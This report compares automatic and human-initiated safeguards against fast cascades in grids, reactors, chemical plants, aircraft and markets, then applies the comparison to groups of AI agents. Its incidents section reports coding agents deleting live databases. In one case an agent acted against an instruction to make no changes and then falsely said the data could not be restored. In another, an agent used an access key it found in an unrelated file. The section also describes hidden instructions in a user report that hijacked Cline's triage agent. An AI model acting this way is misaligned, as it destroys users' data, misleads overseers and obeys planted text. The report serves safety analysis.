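Automatic responses can also cause harm when many safeguards act at once, even if each one correctly protects its owner. A trading firm that pauses after a sudden price fall avoids trading on false prices, but if most firms pause together, the market loses its buyers. A solar plant that disconnects at high voltage avoids damage, but if many plants disconnect together, the grid loses the equipment that was holding the voltage down.

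Albustami and Taha simulated overvoltage cascades in three standard power grid models. In each, they chose the event for which their method predicted the largest cascade. With overvoltage relays, 11, 4 and 17 plants disconnected. Without relays, the voltage reached the disconnection level at only 3, 1 and 1 plants, so most of the plants disconnected only because others had.

Removing the relays would expose equipment to damage, so Albustami and Taha tested other changes. When plants adjusted their reactive power to the voltage, only 2, 0 and 1 plants disconnected in the three grids. Making the relays wait 0.2 seconds instead of 0.05 cut the largest cascade from 17 plants to 6, but had little effect in the other two grids.

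In one tested grid, fast equipment stopped the cascade after the trigger: 73 megavars of extra absorption prevented all four disconnections. In another, the voltage passed the relays' limit within 5 milliseconds, but the fastest device needed 20 milliseconds to start, so even a fully automatic response was too slow. Manually switched reactors made no difference in either grid.

For such cases, engineers have to identify the danger before a triggering event occurs. Albustami and Taha built a 2,000-node grid that reproduces the mechanism of the Iberian blackout and tested 74 possible events on it. Their method flagged all 33 events that would have set off further disconnections, along with 11 that would not have. The check took less than four minutes on a single processor core, so operators could repeat it during the day and connect more reactors while they still had time. But the method needs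 to know the voltage at each relay. In tests on smaller grids, it could not judge 98% of the plants when it had only measurements from the main transmission grid.

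## Which responses should be automatic, and which should a person start?

For every fault they can foresee, designers of nuclear and chemical plants compare the time left before harm occurs with the time an operator needs to respond, and they automate the response if the operator might be too slow. The fastest faults therefore get an automatic response. For slower ones, the choice also depends on how serious a mistaken action would be and whether anyone could undo it.

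### Time limits in nuclear plants

The American Nuclear Society (ANS) publishes a standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, on when a reactor's designers may rely on its operators to act. It covers events in which the reactor has shut down automatically but the plant needs further action to stay safe. The 1994 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, set minimum times for operators to respond. If a design left less time than the minimum, the designers could not assume in their safety analysis that the operators would act, and had to automate the action.

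*A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) gives the standard's figures, where n is the number of separate manipulations an action requires.

| Expected frequency of the event at one reactor | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act | Total if n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 | 1 + n | 7 |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 | 3 + n | 14 |
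| Less than once in 100 years | 20 | 5 + n | 26 |

The times come from simulator measurements at several plants and should cover about 95% of responses. Rarer events get more time, presumably because operators have less practice with them. For the rarest group, an action with five manipulations needs 20 + 5 + 5 = 30 minutes.

Even when operators have enough time, the standard allows them to perform a safety action only if one mistaken manipulation would not take the plant beyond its design requirements, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997). The notice describes how the owner of the Salem plant in New Jersey changed an emergency procedure for keeping water flowing to the reactor core and assumed that operators had 11.3 minutes to carry it out. The NRC found that the owner had not justified this assumption. Operators would have the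 least time if a particular valve failed to close, but the plant's simulator couldn't reproduce that failure, and the analysis ignored plausible operator errors.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses a simpler rule. In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), ONR says a machine should start the safety systems for any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes, and those systems should then keep the plant safe for about 30 minutes without help. ONR acknowledges that this figure doesn't come from a systematic study of response times. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation.

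ONR counts the 30 minutes from the moment the instruments show operators that the plant needs protection, while the guidance of Western European regulators counts from the fault itself. If the instruments take ten minutes to reveal a fault, operators get 30 minutes under ONR's definition but only 20 under the European one. ONR also accepts shorter times for simple tasks, such as stopping a crane when an alarm sounds, because the driver is already at the controls and stopping is always the right action.

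Lee and colleagues, who work for a South Korean reactor design company, consider a blanket 30-minute delay too cautious. Korean safety analyses assumed that operators would take 30 minutes to deal with a break in a pipe that carries water out of the reactor's cooling system. Assuming a longer delay makes the calculated accident worse and reduces the calculated safety margin. The standard's formula gives 7 or 14 minutes, depending on how often such a break is expected. Regulators have not always kept to the formula either. For the American design on which the Korean reactors were modelled, the NRC accepted 10 minutes, although that design's analysis put the break in the 14-minute group.

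Machines also fail less often than operators. In a 1982 cost estimate, NRC's *Item B-17* assumed that automatic controls fail once in 10,000 demands, while trained operators fail once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. These rates were not measured. The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without requiring more automation, because better training, simulators and procedures had addressed its concern.

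More recent rules rely less on general figures. The current edition of the standard, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate and keep track of time limits. The guidance in NRC (2016) calls for timing crews on a simulator of the plant. Every crew has to finish within the time available, with a margin, so a good average isn't enough. If crews can't do this, designers should consider automation.

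### Process safety time

Chemical engineers call the time available the process safety time. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, measure it from the moment an alarm level is reached, and estimate it as

process safety time = (hazardous level − alarm level) / rate of change

They applied this to a design for a plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for plastics. In one part of the plant, a compressor normally discharges gas at 62°C. The alarm sounds at 80°C, and the equipment's limit is 120°C. An industry guideline recommends that operators have at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm, so this alarm can meet it only if the temperature rises by no more than 2°C a minute. In simulations of this fault and two others, operators had far less time than the guideline's minimum. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that the alarms could not count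 as protection against those faults.

Lowering the alarm level to 70°C would give operators 25% more time at the same rate of change. But it would also put the alarm only 8°C above the normal temperature, where ordinary fluctuations are more likely to set it off.

In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, the safety consultants Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) accept shorter times. They recommend that operators finish within half the process safety time, and have more than 5 minutes if they can solve the problem from the control room or more than 10 if they have to go into the plant. They think companies are too reluctant to rely on people, who can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. Even so, they assume that a response fails one time in ten when a single operator has at least 15 minutes, clear instructions and feedback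 on whether the action is working. They also don't count on operators to correct faults they caused themselves, since the cause of the error, such as fatigue, may still be present.

The limits differ partly because a chemical operator can rehearse one response to one alarm, while a reactor crew may have to work out which of many faults has occurred.

Automatic equipment also needs a margin, because it slows down with age, for example when deposits make a valve stick. A common rule is that it should respond within half the process safety time, but Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, calls that figure somewhat arbitrary. Equipment that just meets the rule when new would still be fast enough after ten years if its response slowed by 7% a year. If it slowed by only 0.5% a year, as Dearden suggests for electronics, it could initially take 95% of the process safety time and still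 be fast enough after ten years.

### The cost of false stops

A fast enough response may still not be worthwhile. The rule for requiring extra bank capital applies here too. If acting costs C and would avert a loss of L, it pays on average only when the probability P of that loss satisfies

P > C/L

In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson apply this rule to weather forecasts. If a precaution costs a tenth of the loss, people should take it whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10%.

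When cascades are rare, even a very accurate detector can give mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector checks a system every second, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each time. Over the roughly 31.5 million seconds in a year, it gives about 32 false alarms. If it also catches one real cascade a year, and a machine stops the system after every alarm, only about 3% of the stops respond to a real cascade. Automatic stops are then worthwhile only if each one costs less than about 3% of the loss averted by stopping a cascade. If a cascade would cost $10 million, the limit is about $300,000 per stop.

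A person could check each alarm before stopping the system. In the best case, the person recognises every false alarm and prevents about 32 needless stops a year. But when an alarm is real, some of the loss occurs during the check. An automatic stop is better if the needless stops cause less total loss than the checks do.

| Share of the $10 million loss that occurs during the check | An automatic stop is cheaper if each stop costs less than about |
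|---|---|
| All of it | $300,000 |
| Half | $160,000 |
| 10% | $32,000 |
| 1% | $3,200 |

If a stop costs $50,000, a machine should act automatically when half of the loss would occur while a person checked the alarm, but a person should check first when only 10% would occur. This comparison overstates the value of human checking, because someone who sees 32 false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss them all.

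The machine could also act only after alarms in two successive seconds. If errors in successive seconds were independent, this would reduce false stops to about one every 32,000 years. In practice the improvement would be much smaller, because a faulty sensor usually stays faulty for longer than a second. Waiting also gives the cascade another second to grow. In that time, the number of hosts infected by a worm like Slammer, which doubled every 8.5 seconds, would grow by less than 10%, but a cascade that doubled every tenth of a second would grow about a thousandfold.

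*Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) extends the cost-loss rule to the choice between acting now and waiting for the next forecast. Whether to wait depends on how much more accurate the next forecast is likely to be and how much people gain by acting early.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, although he later said he had not been certain. He doubted the warning because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. No missiles arrived, and the alarm turned out to have been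 set off by sunlight reflected from high clouds.

A missile from the United States would have needed about half an hour to reach the Soviet Union, so a short delay could bring new evidence. If the launches were real, ground radar would eventually detect the missiles. A machine that retaliated on the satellite signal alone would have acted before that evidence arrived. The United States would probably have responded with real missiles, so the automatic response would have started the cascade.

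The cost-loss rule also favours waiting. A retaliatory strike can't stop missiles that are already in the air, so it averts little of the loss, while a mistaken one could kill millions of people. If C is larger than L, no probability is high enough to justify acting. Military planners have argued for a fast response because a country that waits may lose its missiles on the ground, and an enemy who expects this has less reason to fear retaliation.

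Petrov could have been wrong, and another officer might have reported an attack. Even then, Soviet leaders would have had to decide what to do, so nobody knows how close the false alarm came to starting a war. The incident is strong evidence that an automatic launch would have been dangerous, but weaker evidence that people can reliably recognise false alarms.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

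Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they lose track of their position or pass out during a hard turn. Since 2014 the US Air Force has equipped F-16s with a system that can prevent this. A computer continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain map. If the aircraft is about to reach the last point from which it could still pull up, the computer rolls it upright, pulls up sharply and returns control to the pilot.

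The computer is designed to wait until the last moment because fighter pilots often fly low or dive towards the ground. Earlier interventions would disrupt normal flying and give pilots a reason to switch the system off. By the last moment, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so a pilot who hasn't almost certainly needs help.

The computer can wait because it can save the aircraft from a lower height than the pilot can. If a pilot needs two seconds to notice the danger and react, a jet descending at 200 metres per second falls 400 metres in that time, so the pilot has to start responding 400 metres higher than the computer does. Below that height only the computer can save the aircraft, so taking control no longer deprives the pilot of a chance to respond. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

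Designers of other automatic safeguards can rarely copy this timing. The computer can calculate the last safe moment from the aircraft's speed, its ability to climb and the height of the ground. In a market or a power grid, that moment is usually uncertain, so a machine that waited for it would sometimes act too late. Waiting also leaves no time for a second attempt if the first one fails.

### Can anyone undo the action?

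A mistaken pull-up interrupts a flight for a few seconds, while nobody can recall a missile after launch. Many actions lie between these extremes. For example, restarting a reactor after a needless shutdown may take hours or days.

How quickly people can undo a stop affects whether it should be automatic. In the detector example, an automatic stop was worthwhile if it cost less than about $300,000. If each minute of stoppage costs $10,000, the stop is worthwhile only if people can restart the system within about 30 minutes. A faster restart procedure could justify an automatic stop that would otherwise be too expensive.

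Restarting can also be risky. If every client of a computer service reconnects at once, the surge may overload the service again, as in a retry storm. Operators can avoid this by restoring the load in stages, but the stop then lasts longer.

| | Easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| People have time to check | A person or a machine, depending on the cost of false stops | A person |
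| People don't have time to check | A machine | Neither is safe |

When people have no time to check and nobody can undo the action, it is best to change the situation beforehand. Nuclear powers put some of their missiles on submarines, which an attacker can't easily find. Their leaders can then wait to see whether a reported attack is real without losing the ability to retaliate. Slowing the cascade or reducing fragility has the same purpose.

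### Vetoes and holds

Some arrangements split the response between a machine and a person. With a veto, the machine announces an action and carries it out at a set time unless someone cancels it. The machine can wait until the last moment when the action would still work, if anyone can estimate when that is. If a person needs longer than that to investigate, the veto gives them no real control.

Having the machine act when nobody answers a warning makes sense if missing a cascade would be worse than a needless stop. If the action can't be undone, it is usually safer for the machine to do nothing unless a person approves.

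A hold is better suited to cascades that leave no time for a veto. The machine stops the system at once, and a person decides when to release it. The person's response time affects how long the stop lasts, not when it starts. With 32 false alarms a year and 20 minutes to review each one, holds would stop the system needlessly for almost 11 hours a year. A hold also requires a system that can wait safely, so it could work for an exchange, which can halt trading for a few minutes, but not for an aircraft in flight.

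Under ONR's guidance, operators may start a safety system before the automatic signal does, but they should not be able to switch off a correctly working one while the signal still requires it. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania illustrates the danger. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace cooling water escaping through a stuck valve. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut the flow, and part of the core melted.

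Preventing people from overriding a machine is dangerous if the machine is wrong. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. On each flight, a faulty reading from a single sensor led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The crews could cut power to the motor that the software used, but they had to diagnose the problem at low altitude while struggling to control the aircraft. They needed either software that compared several sensors or a much simpler way to override it.

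ONR partly allows for this problem. If a safety system doesn't work properly, operators may intervene at any time to restore it or make the plant safe. They still have to recognise the failure, so ONR asks for instruments that show directly whether the safety system is needed and whether it has worked.

### Using slow warnings to prepare fast responses

People can prepare automatic safeguards for a cascade that would move too fast for them to stop. If they learn weeks ahead that a system has become fragile, they can tighten the limits at which safeguards act, add reserves, or arm safeguards that are too disruptive to use all year. For example, grid operators can connect equipment that lowers excess voltage, and engineers can reduce how many times a program may retry.

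Arming an automatic stop only in fragile periods can prevent most false stops. In the detector example, suppose a slow indicator marks 10% of the year as fragile, and nine out of ten cascades start in those periods. If people arm the stop only then, it produces about three false stops a year instead of 32, and still catches 0.9 cascades a year on average. About 22% of the stops are then justified, compared with 3% before, so a stop is worthwhile even if its harm is up to 22% of the loss it is meant to prevent.

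The drawback is that one cascade in ten happens while the safeguard is switched off. The benefit also depends on the slow indicator. If cascades were no more common in the marked periods than at other times, the justified share would stay at 3% and the safeguard would miss nine cascades out of ten.

A slow warning helps only if people act on it, which is difficult when many people must share the cost. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested this with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could pay up to $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below a threshold, all the players lost 90% of their remaining money.

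Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and halfway through, some of these received a warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 made groups more likely to avoid the loss, though not reliably. The wider range of $84 to $156 did not help.

The payment limit also created a point of no return. Six players could add at most $120 in the last five rounds, so a group that wanted to be certain of reaching $132 needed at least $12 in the fund when the warning came. With the wider range, it needed $36. A group could agree in advance that a warning would automatically raise everyone's payments, so that it wouldn't have to negotiate afterward. The experiment didn't test this.

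### When the warning system stays silent

People also react when no warning comes. *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* (Diekert, Heyen and colleagues, 2025) studies this with the fishery model in which a warning system that gives no warning can lead people to fish harder.

An invented example shows how the total risk can increase. Suppose the tipping point is equally likely to lie anywhere between a catch of 50 and 100. Without a warning system, the managers choose a catch of 60 and accept a 20% risk of collapse.

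With a warning system, the managers start more cautiously, with a catch of 55, where the risk is 10%. If the tipping point lies between 55 and 75, there is a 70% chance that the system warns them and they stay at 55. If they get no warning, they raise the catch to 75. The tipping point has a 40% chance of lying in that range, and the system then has a 30% chance of missing it, which adds 12 percentage points and brings the total risk to 22%.

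Taking more risk can be reasonable. The managers in Diekert and colleagues' model choose the best policy given what they know, and a larger catch may be worth a somewhat higher risk. According to the University of Augsburg, the warning level that reduces risk most differs from the one that adds most economic value, and managers should choose a level between the two. The choice depends on how much they value safety compared with income.

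The result is theoretical and assumes that people directly control the pressure on the system, so it may not carry over to systems in which tipping also depends on outside events. But operators of automatic safeguards could face a similar temptation to loosen limits or disarm a safeguard after a long period without warnings. They could guard against this by letting a warning tighten the limits automatically, but requiring separate evidence that the system has become more robust before anyone loosens them. Limits would then sometimes stay tight for longer than necessary, causing more false stops or lower output.

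## How do these limits apply to populations of AI agents?

The automatic safeguards in power grids and reactors follow rules that people wrote in advance. An AI agent has more freedom. It is a program in which an AI model, usually a language model, chooses its own actions to reach a goal. It can run commands, send messages or place orders, often without a person approving each action. Companies also run agents in groups, where one might plan a piece of software, another write it and a third check it.

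A failure can pass from one agent to another when an agent sends a false statement in a message or stores one in a shared memory or document. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that small errors can grow this way when agents treat one another's output as established and keep reusing unchecked claims. If agents depend on the same tool, one agent can also stop the others by overloading it. Agents that trade can affect each other through prices alone.

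Agents that run on the same flawed model can also all fail at once without a cascade, like the computers in the CrowdStrike outage.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that groups of agents create risks that don't arise with a single agent. These risks include network effects, such as errors that spread from agent to agent, and unstable feedback like that of the 2010 flash crash. Testing each agent separately would miss both.

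### How much time does a chain of steps leave?

A trading program can react to a price within microseconds. A language model takes much longer because it generates its answer piece by piece. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) timed 1,250 answers from agents working in short chains. An answer took 10.5 seconds on average, with model averages ranging from 5.2 seconds for GPT-5.3 to 15.1 seconds for Llama 3.

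If agents work one after another and each step takes s seconds, they finish T/s steps before a response with response time T takes effect. The table rounds down to whole steps.

| Time per step | Steps finished within 1 minute | Steps finished within 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 seconds | 11 | 228 |
| 10.5 seconds | 5 | 114 |
| 15.1 seconds | 3 | 79 |

Suppose a warning comes at the start of a chain and the harmful action is step 30. At 10.5 seconds per step, the agents finish that step after a little over five minutes. A person who can stop them within a minute prevents the harm, but an on-call engineer who needs 20 minutes does not. If the harmful action is step 3, both are too late.

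Real steps vary more in duration than these. An agent running a long software test may take several minutes on one step, while a command to delete a database can take effect in less than a second.

Slow steps also give little protection when many agents work in parallel. Suppose one agent holds a false belief, and each agent that holds it passes it to one new agent per step. If each step takes 10.5 seconds, the number of affected agents doubles almost as fast as the number of computers infected by the Slammer worm did, and passes 1,000 after 105 seconds.

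### Do errors grow or shrink as agents pass them on?

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single error in groups of three or four agents, using six common frameworks (software packages for running agents together). The error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, and they put it in the first agent's standing instructions. In five frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice in every run. In the sixth, an average of 89% of agents did. Some groups included a reviewer, which did not reliably stop the error.

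How fast the error spread depended on who read whose messages. It reached every agent within three messages in groups where every agent read every message, and it moved one agent at a time where each agent passed its work to the next.

How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In two frameworks, a manager agent gave instructions to the others. An error that started with the manager reached every agent, while one that started with a worker reached only 10% to 16% of them. An operator with limited time should therefore check the manager's messages first.

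A later correction also had more work to undo. In one framework, agents had produced one round of work based on the error when the correction came at the second step, but nearly four rounds when it came at the sixth.

The planted notice had an advantage because agents usually follow their standing instructions. When Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim into ordinary messages instead, it rarely affected the final result. When they presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it succeeded in at least 77% of runs in five of the six frameworks. How far an error spreads therefore depends strongly on how authoritative it looks.

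The study by Jamshidi and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents, which wrote about topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all earlier answers. In the chains of three, a score for unsupported claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last. About 55% of tracked claims became more accurate or less risky from one agent to the next, and 7% became worse. But some true statements also disappeared, and factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

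This is weaker evidence of self-correction than it appears. GPT-5.3's average score exactly matches the average for first agents, and Llama 3's exactly matches the average for third agents, which implies that the models always worked in the same order. Llama 3 may make fewer unsupported claims regardless of what it reads first.

The two studies also used different tasks. A model can check a statement about photosynthesis against what it learned in training, but it has to look up whether a company has moved its data. Errors about such local facts are probably more dangerous, because no agent in the group can recognise them from training alone. Both studies used small groups in test conditions, so neither shows how often errors spread among the agents that companies use.

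### Can people measure the fragility of a group of agents?

Xie and colleagues also fitted a model from epidemiology to their results. In the model, an error spreads at first if

β · ρ > δ

Here β is the chance that an agent adopts the error from one other agent in a round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it again. The number ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. If everyone reads everyone else's messages, it is the number of agents minus one. While few agents are affected, their number is multiplied each round by

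1 + βρ − δ

In one framework with a manager, this factor was 1.65, so the number of affected agents would double about every 1.4 rounds.

The researchers then added a defence that splits each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it has confirmed, and returns the message if any claim is false. In the defence's fastest setting, the factor fell to 1.12 and the doubling time rose to about six rounds. Like a throttle on a worm, the defence slowed the error without stopping it. By the time the agents finished their task, the error had reached 18% of them instead of 80%.

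Across the main tests, the defence kept the error out of the final result in 89% of runs in its fastest setting and 94% in its strictest. But successful runs took about 150 seconds in the fastest setting and 218 in the strictest, compared with about 41 seconds for runs without a defence in a related test.

A version that found false claims but did not block them protected only 3% of runs, compared with 2% with no defence. Forty-one seconds would leave a person very little time to read an alert, understand it and stop the agents.

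Operators could estimate β and δ from test runs and use the model to measure fragility before anything goes wrong. But both numbers depend on which error is planted, since agents adopt a supposed company policy more readily than a bare claim. Xie and colleagues describe the threshold as a rule of thumb, not a calibrated predictor.

### How long is a warning of ten rounds?

*Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic-Geometric Co-Evolution* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, March 2026) tested an early-warning monitor on groups of 12 to 15 agents. The monitor tracks what the agents write and which agents influence which others. If agents increasingly repeat one another, for example, the links between them become redundant. The monitor learns from normal runs how the messages and links change together, and raises an alarm when a group departs from that pattern.

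The tests included about 2,000 normal runs and 2,000 with an introduced problem. In runs with an attack, the alarm came an average of 10.2 rounds before the first explicit violation, compared with 5.8 rounds for a monitor that looked only at the text. In failures without an attacker, such as those caused by limited memory or delayed replies, the average was 3.4 rounds, compared with 0.4 for the text-only monitor.

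The study does not report how many seconds a round lasts. The table converts the study's results from rounds to clock time using the step times that Jamshidi and colleagues measured. This conversion assumes that each agent writes once per round.

| Assumption | Lead of 10.2 rounds | Lead of 3.4 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All agents write at once, 5.2 seconds each | 54 seconds | 18 seconds |
| All agents write at once, 10.5 seconds each | 107 seconds | 36 seconds |
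| 12 agents take turns, 10.5 seconds each | 21 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 15 agents take turns, 10.5 seconds each | 27 minutes | 9 minutes |

An engineer who needs 20 minutes to respond would be in time only if the agents took turns and the problem was an attack. In the other cases, a machine would have to pause the agents before a person could investigate.

These lead times are measured to the first message that openly breaks a rule, not to the final harm. If the harm comes several rounds later, people have more time than the table suggests. If an agent deletes a file before any message breaks a rule, they have less, and the warning may come after the damage. Luo and colleagues also report that they detected no violations in the failures without an attacker, so it is unclear which event the 3.4 rounds lead up to.

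The averages may also be too favourable, because the researchers counted the first alarm after they introduced the problem, so an alarm that went off by chance would count as an early warning. In a separate analysis, changes in the links between agents began only about four to seven rounds before the violation.

In normal runs chosen because the agents were working closely together, the monitor gave a false alarm 7% of the time, compared with 32% for a monitor that looked only at the links. At that rate, a company that checked 1,000 such runs a day would get about 70 false alarms. All these results come from synthetic data, and the researchers acknowledge that real systems have delays and human involvement that their simulator may not capture.

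### What has happened in real use?

Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how agents have caused damage outside the laboratory.

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it to make no changes. It then wrongly reported that he couldn't restore the data. Someone who believed that report might have delayed the recovery.

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt part of a cloud service. The Financial Times reported that the resulting outage lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed overly broad access permissions, not the AI.

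In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent was working on a test version when it ran into a problem with its login details. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that also held the backups. The company's founder said the deletion took nine seconds.

These three were single failures, in which one agent took a harmful action and no other agent had to pass it on. A warning when the agent started the deletion would have come too late for a person to stop it. The protection had to be in place earlier, such as a key that didn't permit deletion or a backup stored elsewhere. A provider can also keep deleted data for 48 hours before erasing it, which gives people time to notice. Customers then pay for extra storage, and data they want to destroy quickly remains for longer.

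The fourth incident came closer to a cascade. Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, used another AI agent to sort reports from users. A security researcher showed that hidden instructions in such a report could take control of that agent and let an attacker obtain the keys for releasing Cline's software. In February 2026, an attacker, apparently using this weakness, released a version that installed a third agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. People downloaded that version about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it.

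The failure passed from an agent to a software release and then to thousands of computers. But the new copies of OpenClaw did not infect other computers, so the number affected grew with downloads rather than doubling at a regular interval. Eight hours was long enough for people to interrupt the spread. The researcher had reported the weakness to Cline in January, so Cline had weeks to repair it.

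Such reports are evidence that this kind of damage happens, but not of how often it happens, because people rarely publish an account of an agent that almost deleted a database or of one that worked as intended.

### Could AI speed up a financial crisis?

In markets, agents can affect each other without exchanging messages. In a game-theoretic model, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) find that AI makes financial crises faster and more severe, because firms' systems process information quickly, rely on similar data and have reason to act alike.

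Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, describes the start of a crisis as a choice between running and staying. If a shock looks small, a firm does best to keep its assets or buy more. If the shock threatens its survival, the firm should sell before the others, since the first to sell get the best prices. Each firm therefore tries to predict what the rest will do. AI systems could make that prediction and act on it so quickly that a crisis that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours.

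A central bank that responds by calling a meeting could then be too late. In September 2022, the prices of British government bonds began to fall sharply on a Friday, and the Bank of England started buying bonds the following Wednesday. If a crisis lasted only a few hours, a response that took five days would come after it was over.

Danielsson and Uthemann therefore propose crisis facilities that act automatically. For example, a central bank could promise in advance to lend or to buy assets once prices have fallen by a set amount. The promise might work before anyone uses it. Suppose a fund can sell now at a cost of 4%, or wait and face a 20% chance of a 30% fall. Waiting costs 6% on average, so the fund sells. If the central bank promises to stop the fall at 10%, waiting costs only 2%, and the fund keeps its assets. If most funds do the same, the fall may never happen. (These numbers are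 invented.)

The same promise can encourage the risks it is meant to contain, because a fund whose losses stop at 10% can afford to borrow more. If assets that were worth 100 really have fallen to 75, the central bank still buys them for 90, and the public bears the loss. As with a trading halt, a machine that monitors only prices can't distinguish a panic from a justified fall.

Danielsson accepts that poorly designed triggers would invite this kind of gaming, and notes that central banks prefer to keep their intentions vague. Vagueness gives firms more reason to be careful because they can't count on a rescue, but it also leaves them unsure whether to sell, which is dangerous if their systems decide within seconds. An automatic facility limited to a small amount or a short period could give a committee time to decide without committing the central bank to a full rescue.

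The crises may not be that fast. The predicted shift from days to minutes comes from theory, and nobody has observed it. Danielsson points out that AI can also calm a market, because systems that estimate a shock to be small will buy. Fast crises can also come from people talking to each other, which drove the run on Silicon Valley Bank.

There is little evidence from real markets. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* (Svetlova, 2022) cites the economist Andrew Lo, who attributed the steep fall in share prices on 16 March 2020 to AI models that lost money at the same time. But the pandemic was closing much of the world economy that week, which alone could have made prices fall.

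Switching the AI off may not be a safe alternative. Danielsson argues that firms will come to depend on these systems, so a shutdown could cause more disruption than it prevents. Svetlova quotes a warning that firms might all get worried and use their "kill switches" at once, then switch their systems back on only if others did too. Many trading systems similarly paused together during the flash crash of 2010.

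Central banks take the possibility seriously but don't describe it as a present danger. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in April 2026 that firms had not yet adopted AI in ways that threaten the whole financial system, according to The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning*. In a letter to Parliament that year, the Bank added that the risks will probably increase, perhaps rapidly. Its *Financial Stability in Focus* had already explained that firms' collective behaviour can endanger the system even when each firm manages its own risks well.

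The Bank of England is using simulations to study whether AI agents would sell together under stress, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record concern among members of its AI advisory group that agents may decide too fast for kill switches and for the usual ways of referring a problem to senior staff.

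In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, urged central bankers to prepare so that the next surprise from AI does not test the financial system. She also said that relying on a person to oversee every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic" (quoted in FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*).

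### What can incident reports do?

Laws on AI now require some developers to report serious incidents. The deadlines generally run from when the developer learns of the incident, which may be long after it began.

| Law | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
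| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Several leading developers have signed a voluntary EU code of practice that makes the European deadline more precise. A first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

Even the shortest of these deadlines is too long for a report to stop a fast cascade. At 10.5 seconds per step, a single agent can complete more than 8,000 steps in 24 hours and about 124,000 in 15 days. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and the faulty Cline release was no longer available after eight hours.

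A report can still interrupt a problem that spreads over weeks, such as a flaw that companies copy from one agent to the next. If an agent misuses a common tool at one company, a report can also help others change their agents' permissions before the same thing happens to them, provided the authority passes the information on quickly enough. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information, which would be too late and too general for an urgent warning.

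Over several years, reports could also help engineers estimate how often real cascades occur and set automatic safeguards accordingly. Reports required under current laws will provide only part of the data needed, because the laws apply mainly to severe events and to developers of the largest models. The deletions at Replit's customer and PocketOS would probably not have qualified. Near misses are more common and could reveal fragility earlier, but they mostly go unreported.

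Lower thresholds would bring in more of these cases, but also many trivial ones that officials would have to sort through. Shorter deadlines also have drawbacks, because in the first 24 hours a company often doesn't know what its agent did or why, and the people who write the report may be the ones trying to repair the damage.
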